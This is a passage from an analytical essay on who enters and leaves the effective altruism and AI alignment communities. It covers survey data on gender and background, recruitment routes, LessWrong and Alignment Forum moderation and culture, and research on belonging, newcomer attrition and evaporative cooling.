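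It is easier to explain why so many respondents went to elite universities. Of those who named a university in 2024, nearly 30 per cent had attended one of the top 25 in the world and almost 80 per cent one of the top 200. Oxford, Cambridge and Harvard came up most often. At NYU, students with high test scores agreed with EA no more than other students did, but they were more likely to know what it was (a correlation of 0.17). A separate study surveyed about 100 people on each of several campuses and found that 17 per cent knew of EA at Stanford, 16 per cent at Brown and 3 per cent at Columbia. These differences roughly matched how much outreach each campus had received.

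This pattern is labelled "unequal awareness" in the first section's table. EA's organisers focused on certain universities, and the members came from there. The community's choices were therefore a kind of filter, but one that could work even if nobody at the neglected universities found EA's manners off-putting.

### Alignment researchers and the pool they come from

The main source for alignment research is AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, posted two questionnaires on LessWrong and the EA Forum in spring 2024 and promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. About 125 grant-funded alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who spent at least five hours a week on some other cause took part. Men outnumbered women by about two to one among the effective altruists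 and by almost nine to one among the alignment researchers. Most of the researchers were under 30, and 18 per cent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

Alignment researchers mostly come from technical fields where women were already scarce, so the fair comparison is with the gender ratio in those fields, not an even split. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts women at 27.65 per cent of the leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, or one woman to 2.6 men, and finds that the ratio has barely changed since 2010 in almost every country. Interface's *AI's Missing Link* (2024), a brief from a European think tank, covers a wider group of nearly 1.6 million AI professionals worldwide and puts women at 22 per cent, or one to 3.5, inferring gender from first names.

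Dividing nine by these figures gives 3.4 with Stanford's pool and 2.5 with Interface's. So if men and women in AI agree equally about the importance of alignment, the men are still about three times as likely as the women to be in AE Studio's sample.

A sample of 125 with nine men per woman contains 12 or 13 women, about 50 short of parity. If the sample had matched the AI workforce, it would have had 28 women by Interface's count or 35 by Stanford's. The shortage of women in AI therefore accounts for 28 to 35 of the 50 missing women, leaving 15 to 22 unexplained.

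That remainder may partly reflect how the survey recruited people. Researchers who never look at LessWrong or the EA Forum had little chance of seeing it. If a larger share of them are women, AE Studio measured the audience of those two forums as much as the field. Chance is a smaller concern. With a sample this size, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 16 men per woman, and even 5 is well above the ratio in either pool.

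Figures from MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety research, suggest that this did happen to some extent, or that the field was changing. In winter 2023–24, there were four men per woman among its fellows and twelve among their mentors. Among applicants, the ratio was 4.6 for that winter and 2.6 for the following summer. The summer figure matches Stanford's ratio for American AI authors, so women were no scarcer among that round's applicants than among those authors. One cohort is weak evidence, but it fits a field whose senior people are overwhelmingly male and whose newcomers are less so. MATS (2026) received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort alone, so the number of newcomers is also large by now.

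AE Studio surveyed only technical researchers, so its gender ratio should not be taken as the ratio for AI safety as a whole. Across two rounds of MATS applications, 719 applicants gave their gender. Men were most over-represented among those interested in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, and women among those interested in AI governance.

Students in the NYU survey also read that some experts consider uncontrolled AI the greatest risk of human extinction. Men and women found this argument equally plausible, but when the researchers asked which careers would interest them if they had the skills, men were more interested than women in reducing risk from AI (a correlation of 0.16). Few of these students had met an effective altruist or an alignment researcher, so they can hardly have been reacting to the community's tone.

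A correlation of 0.16 is small, but it matters more at the extremes. If interest follows a bell curve in both sexes, a difference of that size would mean about two men for every woman among the most interested two or three per cent. This can't simply be deducted from the remaining gap of three, because computing students were also much more interested in AI careers, and the comparison with the AI workforce already accounts for most of those students being men. Still, it shows that people who agree equally can differ in how much they take part, for reasons that predate any contact with the community.

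About 55 per cent of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some degree, compared with about 80 per cent of AE Studio's effective altruists. At NYU, liberal students were slightly less drawn to AI careers than conservative students. Yet AE Studio found only four conservatives in alignment, fewer than these results might suggest.

### The routes in

The EA Survey also asks where people first heard of effective altruism. In 2024 the most common answers were a personal contact (17.9 per cent), 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) and a book, article or blog post (12.7 per cent). Men and women arrived by noticeably different routes. Combining these answers with the overall numbers of men and women gives the gender ratio for each route.

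| First heard of EA through | Women (%) | Men (%) | Men per woman on this route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal contact | about 25 | 15.2 | 1.6 |
| A local or university group | 11.4 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| 80,000 Hours | 19.5 | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| A podcast | 4.4 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| LessWrong | 3.6 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.4 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

(For women and personal contacts the published results give both 25.2 and 25.5 per cent, a difference that changes nothing here.)

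The two rationalist sites brought in the groups with by far the most uneven gender ratios. About 130 men but only about 17 women in the survey had first heard of EA through Astral Codex Ten. This is the survey's clearest sign that rationalist spaces select by gender, although it isn't clear how they do so. Women may seldom come across the sites, or may not like what they find there.

LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten bring too few people into EA to explain its overall gender gap. Without everyone who came from those sites, EA would still have 2.3 men per woman, compared with 2.6 now. Even among people who heard of EA from someone they knew, there are three men for every two women.

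Women were about ten percentage points more likely than men to name a personal contact, but only part of that gap can be evidence that women need a personal invitation more. The rest arises because 31 per cent of the men came through Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong, podcasts or the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared with 14 per cent of the women, so the other routes together account for a larger share of the women. Among people who came by those other routes, 29 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men named a personal contact, a gap of seven points.

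How people found EA also differed by race. Respondents who were not White were more likely than White respondents to have first heard of it from 80,000 Hours (22.4 per cent against 13.4) or a local group (11.6 against 7.5), and much less likely to have heard of it from a podcast (2.9 against 8.6). Asked what had helped them get involved later on, 26 per cent of White respondents and 17 per cent of the others named Astral Codex Ten. Deliberate outreach by organisations, such as careers services and student groups, seems to have reached a more mixed set of people than blogs and podcasts that gathered an audience on their own.

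The analysts also read 1,196 written answers to see whether outreach had played a part. In 31.2 per cent of cases, someone had actively promoted EA to the person, for example through an advert or a group's stall. In another 24 per cent, the person had come across something effective altruists had made, such as a website on ethical careers. The other 44.8 per cent had heard of EA without any outreach, often from a friend or relative or in the press. A movement has much less control over whom its members talk to than over its adverts.

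Highly engaged members were more likely than less engaged ones to have first heard of EA through a personal contact (19.9 per cent against 15.6) or a group (10.1 against 6.4). They were less likely to have first heard of it through the blog Astral Codex Ten (5.4 per cent against 11.9). Many of the blog's readers seem to like EA's ideas but stay at the edge of the movement, perhaps because they prefer reading to meetings or have found EA's own circles less congenial than the blog. The figures are also partly due to the blog having advertised the survey. When the analysts excluded everyone who had reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten, the share of respondents who had first heard of EA there fell from 8.4 to 4.6 per cent.

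When asked what had been important for getting involved, 61 per cent of the highly engaged named personal contact with effective altruists, compared with 27 per cent of the less engaged. These figures support the sociologists' view of friendship less strongly than they appear to, because they leave out sympathisers who had a friend in EA but never joined. McAdam raised this objection about surveys of activists. People also make friends through deep involvement, so some of the highly engaged may be crediting people they met after they joined.

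The main way people first hear of EA has changed. In 2014, 39 per cent of respondents had first heard of it on LessWrong, but by 2024 the figure was in single digits. The share who first heard of it through 80,000 Hours rose from between 3 and 5 per cent to nearly 16 per cent, and was a quarter among the newest members. This shift from a forum with more than five men per woman to a careers service with about two may be one reason why recent recruits include more women.

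### Temperament and habits of thought

AE Studio found that both effective altruists and alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. An older and larger survey found the opposite. In 2018, about 1,500 respondents to the EA Survey took a short personality test, and its analysts compared them with people of the same sex and age. Men in their twenties and thirties, who made up most of the sample, scored lower on neuroticism than other men their age, by a bit more than a third of a standard deviation.

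The surveys took place six years apart and used different tests and different ways of choosing respondents. AE Studio's respondents were all working on a cause for several hours a week or doing funded research, whereas the 2018 sample included people with much looser ties. The surveys still disagreed on neuroticism when the 2018 data was restricted to people who volunteered more than five hours a week. The 2018 survey measured each trait with only two questions, so it is not obviously the better survey. For now there is no good reason to believe that these communities attract unusually anxious or unusually calm people.

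The evidence is more consistent on moral attitudes. Of 226 effective altruists who completed the measures of expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus, 81 per cent scored at least 5 on both, compared with 14 per cent of the American adults and 12 per cent of the NYU students. Members are far more likely than other people to hold the movement's values, but about one in eight other people holds similar values, so very few of the people who share these values belong to the movement.

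Members also differ in how they like to think. The 2018 respondents averaged 4.35 out of 5 on "need for cognition", a taste for abstract and difficult problems. This was higher than in samples of the American and British public, though the large number of men in EA explains some of the difference. People who had pledged part of their income to charity through the EA organisation Giving What We Can scored higher than the Mechanical Turk participants on actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own opinions.

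In a separate group of 96 NYU undergraduates from one business school's recruitment pool, open-minded thinking did not predict who agreed with EA's ideas or wanted to learn more about them. It was associated with willingness to change career to do good. The trait is common among people who have joined EA, yet it has little to do with liking the ideas on first reading. Either selection or socialisation could produce that pattern in a community that prizes a certain way of arguing, and this sample is too small and narrow to show which one did.

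## How do norms, tone and online forums sort newcomers to AI safety?

Men outnumber women by more than five to one among people who first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, and what newcomers encounter there may help explain why. LessWrong and the smaller, related Alignment Forum publish their rules and host open debate about them, so the rules are easy to describe, but it is much harder to determine whom they keep out.

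### Getting a first post accepted

LessWrong's moderators read every newcomer's first post and first comment before it goes live. *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, by one of the site's lead moderators, says they look for newcomers who show some grasp of the site's ideas about reasoning, make their main point early, and address arguments that other users have already made. Posts about AI must meet a higher standard because news about AI brings in so many newcomers. Moderators put rejected submissions on a public page without the username and send the writer feedback.

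According to *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), LessWrong moderators used to let in almost anything earnest or tolerably written, then downvote what they thought was bad. In spring 2023 Yudkowsky wrote about AI in Time magazine, and many new readers arrived. For a while that year, moderators were rejecting about nine comments a day and accepting two or three from newish users, a rejection rate of nearly four in five, though many of the rejected comments may have come from people with little to contribute. A newcomer rejected that August asked, in *Issue with AI alignment diversity of opinions as competetive*, how many others had also been turned away, but nobody seems to have followed up on those people.

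The guide also strongly encourages newcomers to read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. The originals run to about 700 posts, an edited version to about 400 and a selection of highlights to 50. Nobody has to finish them before posting, but regulars expect others to know the main concepts by name. One of these is "conservation of expected evidence". Suppose you think it 60 per cent likely that a company is hiding a safety problem, and you see a 20 per cent chance that a search will turn up a memo that would raise your estimate to 90 per cent. Then finding no memo has to lower it, to 52.5 per cent, because

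P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E),

where H is the cover-up and E is the memo. The average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, must equal your present belief. Someone who would treat the memo as proof of a cover-up, and its absence as proof of a really good cover-up, has made a mistake that a LessWrong regular can point out in four words.

Any statistician knows that equation, but few would know the nickname. Yudkowsky estimated in 2014 that 60 per cent of the Sequences was standard material and another 25 per cent could be found elsewhere with some effort. So a statistician or philosopher may already hold most of the ideas and still sound like an outsider. To that extent the vocabulary is a cultural filter, since it separates people who think alike by where they learned to think that way. But academic training doesn't always make the Sequences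 redundant. Scott Alexander read them after a philosophy degree and remembers being "shocked and excited".

The guide lists the kinds of people the site suits, including those who are nerdy, like to be pedantic and precise, enjoy betting on their beliefs and don't mind reading a lot. One reader of a draft said it sounded like instructions for auditioning for a prestigious club. Another user replied in *Feedback please New User's Guide to LessWrong* that heavy requirements would certainly filter people out, and that this was probably good on balance. The first reader withdrew the complaint after a rewrite. But a commenter on the finished guide warned that the slogan "rationalists should win" would still scare off a certain kind of friend, who would take it to mean winning against other people.

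Since 2026 the site has also been strict about text written by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* now forbids first-time writers to use any. Established users must put such text in a labelled block, and software rejects posts that look too machine-written. The moderators explain in *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* that readers take a post as evidence of what its author believes, and that this stops being true if the author can't defend a sentence because a machine wrote it. People who aren't fluent in English may write in their own language and have a model translate it word for word.

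That exception does not help a native speaker whose prose is odd. When the moderators announced an earlier version of the policy, a user with a self-described "weird" brain compared two comments from the same discussion. The one written with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had 13 upvotes, and the one written without help had 1. This is only an anecdote, and the comment with more votes may have made a better point. But if voters respond to style as well as ideas, the rule removes one way for people who think clearly but write awkwardly to get their ideas considered.

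### Karma

Once a newcomer passes review, other users judge their contributions by voting. Upvotes and downvotes add up to a score called karma, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. Anyone can also cast a "strong" vote by holding the button down. One user estimated that a strong vote counted for at least six ordinary ones. Comments also have a separate agreement vote that doesn't affect karma, so that readers can upvote a good argument even if they disagree with its conclusion.

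On LessWrong, karma limits how often people can post. *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, by the moderator Raymond Arnold, sets out the rules as of January 2025. Users with less than 5 karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week, while those at −1 or below can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Users whose recent contributions are poorly received face stricter limits. These stricter limits at first applied to established users too, including one who thought it absurd to be told to slow down when their last twenty comments went back months. Moderators later restricted them to people with negative karma. Arnold concedes that the limits will sometimes catch newcomers who post in good faith, and compares this to being caught in a spam filter.

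He also responds to the complaint that LessWrong punishes dissent. He says well-argued dissent is usually received very well, and that for a long time the site's most upvoted post was a critique of Yudkowsky's own institute. But by his account, weak comments tend to get a few upvotes if they agree with the consensus and a few downvotes if they disagree. This is his impression from watching votes, and he has not published a count. If he is right, this matters a great deal for newcomers, whose first comments are often weak. Those who disagree with the regulars would have to argue well from the start to avoid downvotes, while those who agree would have time to improve. The newcomers who disagree include people who accept that AI is dangerous but have different reasons for thinking so.

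### Joining the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is harder to get into. LessWrong's team launched it in 2018 for established researchers, and the two sites share a database. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, but only selected LessWrong posts appear on the Alignment Forum. The forum had 50 to 100 members, according to its 2021 list of frequently asked questions, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can post without review and promote other people's work.

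Doing alignment research for a living does not qualify someone for membership of the AI Alignment Forum. Administrators are likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited by a person's work, and the best way to excite them is to post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. Non-members can also submit work directly to the Alignment Forum and wait a few days for a decision.

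*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a 2021 account by a co-author of a review that summarised 70 papers on interpretability, describes three applications to join the forum and a refusal. The researcher could get an answer only by having a personal contact ask. The review appeared on the forum, but the researcher could not reply to comments on it because of what an administrator called a bug.

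The administrator replied that staff consulted the form when they next decided whom to invite, but didn't really treat it as an application. They almost never invited anyone they did not already trust. The researcher answered that getting a safety paper into an AI conference had been easier, and warned that the forum risked looking like an "old boys' club". Academic conferences also reject many people, but a stranger can submit a paper without first earning insiders' trust.

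The administrator had a good reason for keeping the Alignment Forum closed. Before the launch, almost all the researchers the team consulted said they would not take part in an open forum, because open forums fill up with poor comments. However, many of the researchers the team most wanted already read LessWrong, so the design suited people who had no objection to LessWrong. The forum also relies on unwritten standards to choose members. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, another administrator described checking whether someone's comments were worth promoting, but found it hard to say what made a comment helpful. People who have spent years on the site have a better chance of guessing which comments will count as helpful.

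Some academics would rather not be seen on LessWrong. In a post that Transformer quotes, Montreal professor David Krueger says some of the forum's past claims, such as that AIs might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do, convince established researchers that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and feel most certain. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the alignment community to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

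### Blunt argument

LessWrong's users largely agree on how to describe its tone but disagree about whether they enjoy it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, has often asked people to describe its culture. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), he says that more than half the time he hears one of two answers, and he thinks both are right. Some people value LessWrong because it forces them to get their arguments in order. Others say that when they put a lot of work into a post, commenters tear apart some side point and imply that the author is an idiot.

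Habryka was first impressed by how people argued on LessWrong, a few years before he took charge of the site. In a chat message from about 2013, he told a friend that he had just watched two strangers there argue about economics. After half a dozen exchanges, one of them said he had changed his mind, and Habryka wondered whether this had ever happened on the internet before.

In 2025 Habryka banned one of LessWrong's best-known critics, Said Achmiz, for three years. In the typical thread Habryka describes, Achmiz asks a short question that could be curiosity or an accusation. The author writes a long answer, Achmiz calls it inadequate, and the author tries again. By the third round most readers have left, and nearly all the votes come from moderators and a few very active users whose votes carry a lot of weight. The author sees his replies voted down, decides that much of LessWrong hates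 him, and probably never posts again. Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, three commenters who spend ten minutes each can take up two and a half hours of an author's time.

A friend of Achmiz who has written more than 100 posts for the site replied in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026) that nobody can have the first of Habryka's two LessWrongs without the second. The reply argues that a forum makes people sharpen their arguments only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including small things. It adds that the unhappy authors never claim their critics were mistaken. It also describes a post that readers misunderstood despite months of work on it. Achmiz would not call the proposed rewrites clear until the author gave up a favourite analogy, and the passage improved.

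That is a fair defence of the criticism, but it doesn't show who leaves. Accurate criticism can drive people away as surely as unfair criticism can, and the person defending it here has used the site for seventeen years. Habryka's evidence is also incomplete. He bases his picture of the discouraged author on conversations and long experience as a moderator, and gives no figures for how many people stopped posting after such a thread.

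Regulars also have milder but equally distinctive habits, such as saying "a 1 per cent chance" instead of "extremely unlikely". A forecaster may find this refreshing, while a historian may find it falsely precise. Regulars also try to practise what rationalists call decoupling, which means judging a claim separately from what saying it usually signals about the speaker. If someone suggests that women are naturally worse at abstract thought, the decoupling response is to ask for the evidence. A woman in the room may also wonder what the speaker thinks of her and whether she wants to stay.

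An effective altruist who admires this openness has pointed out that after a remark like that, the next speaker is unlikely to be a woman, so the discussion loses some of the views that free argument is supposed to bring out. The same writer held unorthodox opinions about AI for years and does not recall anyone in EA thinking less of them for it. Members apparently tolerate disagreement about AI, but they disagree about how far to extend the same tolerance to, for example, claims about genetic differences between races. By this account, most hold ordinary liberal views on race, but some will not turn advocates of race science away from their parties, which makes other guests uneasy.

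### Too friendly

University EA groups put people off for nearly the opposite reason. One student had read much of the Sequences and known about EA for years before arriving at university. The local group offered newcomers a walk with a committee member, who would explain EA and give careers advice. To the student, this felt like a religious society trying too hard, and a rumour that EA tricked people into signing away their future income convinced them to stay away. They later met older members who were good company and didn't try to convert anyone, and were gradually drawn in. This is among the clearest first-hand accounts of a cultural filter, because the student was already interested in EA when the group's approach put them off.

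On the EA Forum, the student described several friends. One went to an introductory talk and now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, but stayed out of EA because she felt she couldn't be only partly involved. Another raised objections in the first session of an introductory course. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and then built on the claims he had disputed. A third calls EA a cult, although he has apparently never been to an EA event.

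The student blamed groups that measured success by the number of "highly engaged" recruits. Some organisers read from scripts and logged their conversations with students in a contacts database. Someone who is quickly persuaded counts as a recruit within a year, whereas someone who questions the arguments may take much longer or never be counted. If so, the two main routes into AI safety may select for opposite traits, with student groups favouring people who go along with an argument and LessWrong favouring people who attack it.

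As a first-year student at Columbia, Dave Banerjee heard that its EA club was a cult. The rumour that kept the mathematicians away made him curious. He became the club's president, then resigned and left EA. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) criticised the groups' habits of reasoning, called their retreats potentially manipulative and argued that paying student organisers may do harm. He admits that the piece came out angrier than he intended, and that he knows about other groups only from talking to organisers at selective American universities.

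Groups with the same beliefs can still filter newcomers differently. An organiser in touch with several EA and AI safety groups imagined two that both put AI safety first. Members of the first treat that conclusion as self-evident and discourage questions, while members of the second hold it tentatively and can talk openly about their group's social pressures. The same student could easily leave the first group but join the second. How often this happens is unknown.

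### Evidence from classrooms, universities and wikis

No experiment has tested the norms of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or EA's student groups, but researchers have tested similar cues elsewhere. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Ambient Belonging* (2009), Sapna Cheryan and colleagues brought about 40 Stanford students who were not studying computer science into a room in the computer science building. The room contained either objects such as a *Star Trek* poster and video games, or a nature poster and other objects without geeky associations. Women who saw the geeky objects reported less interest in computer science than men did, but women who saw the other objects were about as interested as men.

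In further studies in the same paper, people chose between workplaces that differed only in their objects. Women avoided the geeky one even when everyone working there was a woman, so they were reacting to more than the number of men. In a 2016 study by Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff, 68 per cent of high-school girls and 48 per cent of high-school boys preferred a classroom without the geeky objects.

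LessWrong has cultural cues similar to the *Star Trek* posters. Its guide, for instance, recommends Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction as a good place to start. But the first experiment on the posters was small, and much of the follow-up work comes from the same researchers, who mostly measured what people said they would like a few minutes after seeing a room. A poster also reveals little about a computer scientist's work, whereas a new LessWrong user will be reading the site's long, pedantic threads. Someone who dislikes those threads and leaves may be right that the site doesn't suit them.

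Researchers have also studied how a field's perceived demands relate to who enters it. For *Expectations of Brilliance Underlie Gender Distributions across Academic Disciplines*, Sarah-Jane Leslie, Andrei Cimpian and colleagues (2015) asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines how far top scholarship in their field requires brilliance, meaning a special aptitude that can't be taught. Fields that stressed brilliance more tended to have a smaller share of women among their new PhDs. The correlation was about −0.6, so differences in this belief could account for about 36 per cent of the variation between fields. Philosophy, for example, stressed brilliance more than psychology did and had a smaller share of women.

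The economists Donna Ginther and Shulamit Kahn objected that fields that prize brilliance also tend to attract students with high mathematics scores, and that the link disappeared once they controlled for those scores. Leslie's team disputed their analysis. A correlation across 30 fields is unlikely to settle the argument, but experiments avoid part of the problem. In 2018 Lin Bian and colleagues reported six experiments, with about 1,300 participants, that varied the description of an opportunity such as an internship. Asking for brilliance rather than dedication reduced women's interest relative to men's. Only the wording changed, so the mathematics involved could not explain the difference.

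An AE Studio survey asked effective altruists how much they valued various traits and how much they thought their community valued them. They overestimated how much others valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued work ethic, people skills and the ability to collaborate. Alignment researchers made the same mistake to a lesser degree. In written answers, the researchers also said that intellectual capacity and mathematical ability set their field apart.

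Newcomers learn what a community values largely from its members, so they may get an exaggerated impression of how much it values intelligence. If Leslie and her colleagues are right, that would discourage women more than men, even though most members care less about intelligence than they seem to. This connection is only a guess. AE Studio asked existing members about intelligence in general, not newcomers about talent that can't be taught. EA members also overestimated how much their community values intelligence by more than alignment researchers did, yet EA has the more even gender ratio, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

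Wikipedia is the closest parallel to how LessWrong handles first posts. Its English edition lost more than a third of its active editors in the years after 2007. To find out why, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues judged by hand which of newcomers' first edits had been made in good faith (*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, 2013). They found that established editors, using new software for catching vandals, were rejecting more good-faith work, even though newcomers had not become noticeably worse. Newcomers whose early edits were rejected were less likely to be editing some months later.

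In 2018 TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill tested several of these findings on hundreds of other wikis and got similar results. Because rejection is not random, a clumsy editor who was rejected might have given up anyway, although Halfaker's team controlled for edit quality as well as they could. Hill and Shaw (2021) came closer to isolating the effect of a barrier by studying 136 wikis that suddenly began to require an account to edit. The requirement stopped a large share of the bad contributions, but most of the contributions it stopped were good.

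If such a small obstacle deters good contributors, LessWrong's review and reading list probably deter some too. The evidence from wikis doesn't show how many. Wikis need thousands of people to fix commas and add facts, whereas a forum for difficult arguments can thrive on a few hundred good writers. A researcher could repeat part of Halfaker's study using LessWrong's public page of rejected posts, by grading the posts blind and counting how many were worth keeping. The page hides usernames, so the researcher would need the moderators' help to learn which writers came back.

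### What strict norms protect

LessWrong's moderators know that they lose people, but they argue that a laxer site would lose other, perhaps better, people. Arnold says that confused posters who sound technical drive away those doing "real work", and the researchers consulted about the Alignment Forum described a similar effect on themselves. Review may also be kinder to newcomers than downvotes. *[New] Rejected Content Section* tells them that the worst that can happen now is some feedback from a moderator, whereas before, many users might have downvoted them.

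An experiment supports part of this. In 2019 J. Nathan Matias published a study of 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science forum, in which he displayed the forum's rules at the top of a randomly chosen subset. Where the rules appeared, newcomers were about 8 percentage points more likely to comply, and their participation rose by 70 per cent on average. Many people apparently feel safer joining in when they can see that a forum is moderated. However, Matias tested a short notice whose rules included a ban on abuse, and did not test the effect of a 50-essay reading list or a demand for skill.

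One defence of LessWrong's blunt tone is that politer norms also filter people out. In an ordinary office, someone who corrects a colleague's minor error in front of everyone soon learns not to. Habryka describes professional communities in which people protect one another's reputations by constantly praising one another and saying nothing bad about anyone. Some people who can't or won't play along have found LessWrong to be the first place where nobody minds their bluntness. Explicit norms can also help those who are bad at guessing unspoken ones. A gentler LessWrong might keep authors who now leave after harsh criticism, but lose some of the people who came for the arguments.

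Personality data are consistent with the idea that warm student groups draw people into EA while blunt forums draw people into alignment. AE Studio found that effective altruists were significantly more agreeable than the general population, while alignment researchers were slightly less agreeable, though not by a statistically significant margin. But men tend to score lower on agreeableness than women, so the larger share of men among the alignment researchers may account for much of the gap between the two groups. Years of arguing on LessWrong could also make people less agreeable.

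## Who leaves, and does leaving make the groups more alike?

If alignment researchers really are less agreeable than other people, agreeable people may have stayed away, or they may have joined and then left. Years of argument may also have made the researchers less agreeable. Departure is harder to study than entry because people who have left a movement seldom answer its surveys.

### Two accounts of uneven departure

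In 1987 the psychologist Ben Schneider argued that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". In his model, people are attracted to organisations whose members resemble them, organisations select applicants who fit, and misfits leave (summarised in Jackson and Chung, *The People Make the Place Complicated*, 2008). Psychologists call this attraction-selection-attrition. "Selection" here means only the choice of applicants, whereas sociologists use the word more broadly, for all three steps. Schneider expected the range of personalities in an organisation to shrink over time.

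Yudkowsky had a different puzzle in mind. Some groups seem to come out of a scandal or a failed prophecy more fervent than before. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance: people who have given up a great deal for a belief cannot bear to admit they were wrong, so they believe harder. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, suggested that a group's average fervour can rise even if no individual's does. Physicists can cool a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, since those atoms take more than their share of the energy with them. After a shock, Yudkowsky argued, a group's doubters escape first, and they had been holding the others back. He gave the example of Ayn Rand's followers, many of whom broke away with Nathaniel Branden when her affair with him came out. The people who stayed with Rand were mostly those who believed in her most. (A commenter on *Evaporative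 cooling of group beliefs current example* pointed out that Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier.)

Suppose eight people meet to discuss AI, and their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from 10 to 90 per cent. Anyone whose estimate is at least 25 points below the group's average feels out of place and quits.

| Stage | Estimates of those present (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
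| At the start | 10, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 54 |
| After one departure | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 60 |
| After two | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 65 |
| After three | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 70 |

The average has risen by 16 points although nobody has changed their mind. The person at 40 per cent started near the middle and became the group's sceptic only because two others left. Yudkowsky warned that the same thing happens when groups expel people, and advised tolerating dissenters for longer than seems justified. An articulate contrarian makes milder critics look reasonable. On that view, LessWrong's ban on Said Achmiz has a hidden drawback, though Yudkowsky also thought that technical discussion required some exclusion.

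The misfits Schneider describes could be at either end of the range. If everyone at least 25 points from the average in either direction quits, the people at 10, 80 and 90 per cent leave at once, and the rest range from 30 to 70, with an average of 50. In both versions the estimates end up spanning 40 points instead of 80, so the group becomes more alike, but it becomes more extreme only when people leave from just one end.

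The most extreme members may also be the ones who leave. Commenters on Yudkowsky's idea discussed a Mormon splinter group that broke away about a century ago because it refused to give up polygamy, which presumably left the main church more moderate. In 2025, Ozy Brennan and others wrote about high-control groups at the edge of the rationalist community, meaning groups that direct much of a member's daily life. If such a group attracts the people with the strongest views, the wider community should become more moderate, while the offshoot, with few doubters, should become more extreme.

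To confirm evaporative cooling, a researcher would need a record of what everyone believed before anyone left. Leaving newcomers aside, the change in a group's average then splits into two parts:

M₂ − M₁ = (S₁ − M₁) + (S₂ − S₁),

where M₁ and M₂ are the group's averages before and after, and S₁ and S₂ are the averages, at those same two times, of the people who stayed. The first bracket is the effect of departures and the second is the effect of changed minds. In the table the first is 16 points and the second is zero. Cognitive dissonance would produce the reverse. Some turnover happens anyway, so the first bracket should also be larger after a shock than in an ordinary year.

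### Tests of the two accounts

Tests of Schneider's model have had mixed results. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, an early test, found no relationship between similarity of temperament and whether people left an organisation.

A much larger test, *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025), used a German national panel that recorded people's jobs and measured their personalities several times between 2005 and 2017. It calculated how far apart pairs of people were on five broad traits. For 2005 to 2009, two people who both stayed in an occupation had started out 22.85 points apart on average, while someone who stayed and someone who left had started out 22.90 points apart. The gap was in the same direction in every period examined, so people who fit in less well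 did leave more often, but it was tiny, at about 0.2 per cent in that period and 1.6 per cent in the widest case. Each worker also appears in many pairs, so the result is less certain than a comparison of over a million pairs would suggest.

Rossetti and colleagues found that similar people also entered similar occupations, and that people who stayed in similar occupations grew more alike. Selection, attrition and socialisation therefore all had weak effects at the same time. These effects might be stronger in a community whose members share houses and friends than in an occupation, but nobody has measured these communities in the same way.

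One of Yudkowsky's examples no longer supports his idea. He drew on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by three psychologists who infiltrated a group near Chicago. Its leader, Dorothy Martin, expected a great flood in December 1954 and rescue by flying saucer. According to the book, the believers became more eager to spread their message after the saucers failed to arrive. Yudkowsky noted that one member had left immediately, and asked whether that person was likely to have been an average member. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, found in newly unsealed archives that Martin recanted, her group soon dissolved and its recruiting stopped. The doubters therefore did not leave a hardened core behind.

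Kelly also argues that scholars have overestimated how often religious groups survive a failed prophecy, since the survivors are easier to find. Claims about evaporative cooling could have the same bias, because people notice a small, fanatical remnant and forget a group that broke up.

### How many people leave effective altruism

Estimates of how many people stay in EA for about five years range from 16 to 74 per cent, mostly because they count different things. Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series How Long Do EAs Stay in EA* compares three of them. The highest is based on 2014 figures from Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation, in which 5.8 per cent of members a year had stopped donating or stopped replying. At that rate, 74 per cent (0.942⁵) would remain after five years.

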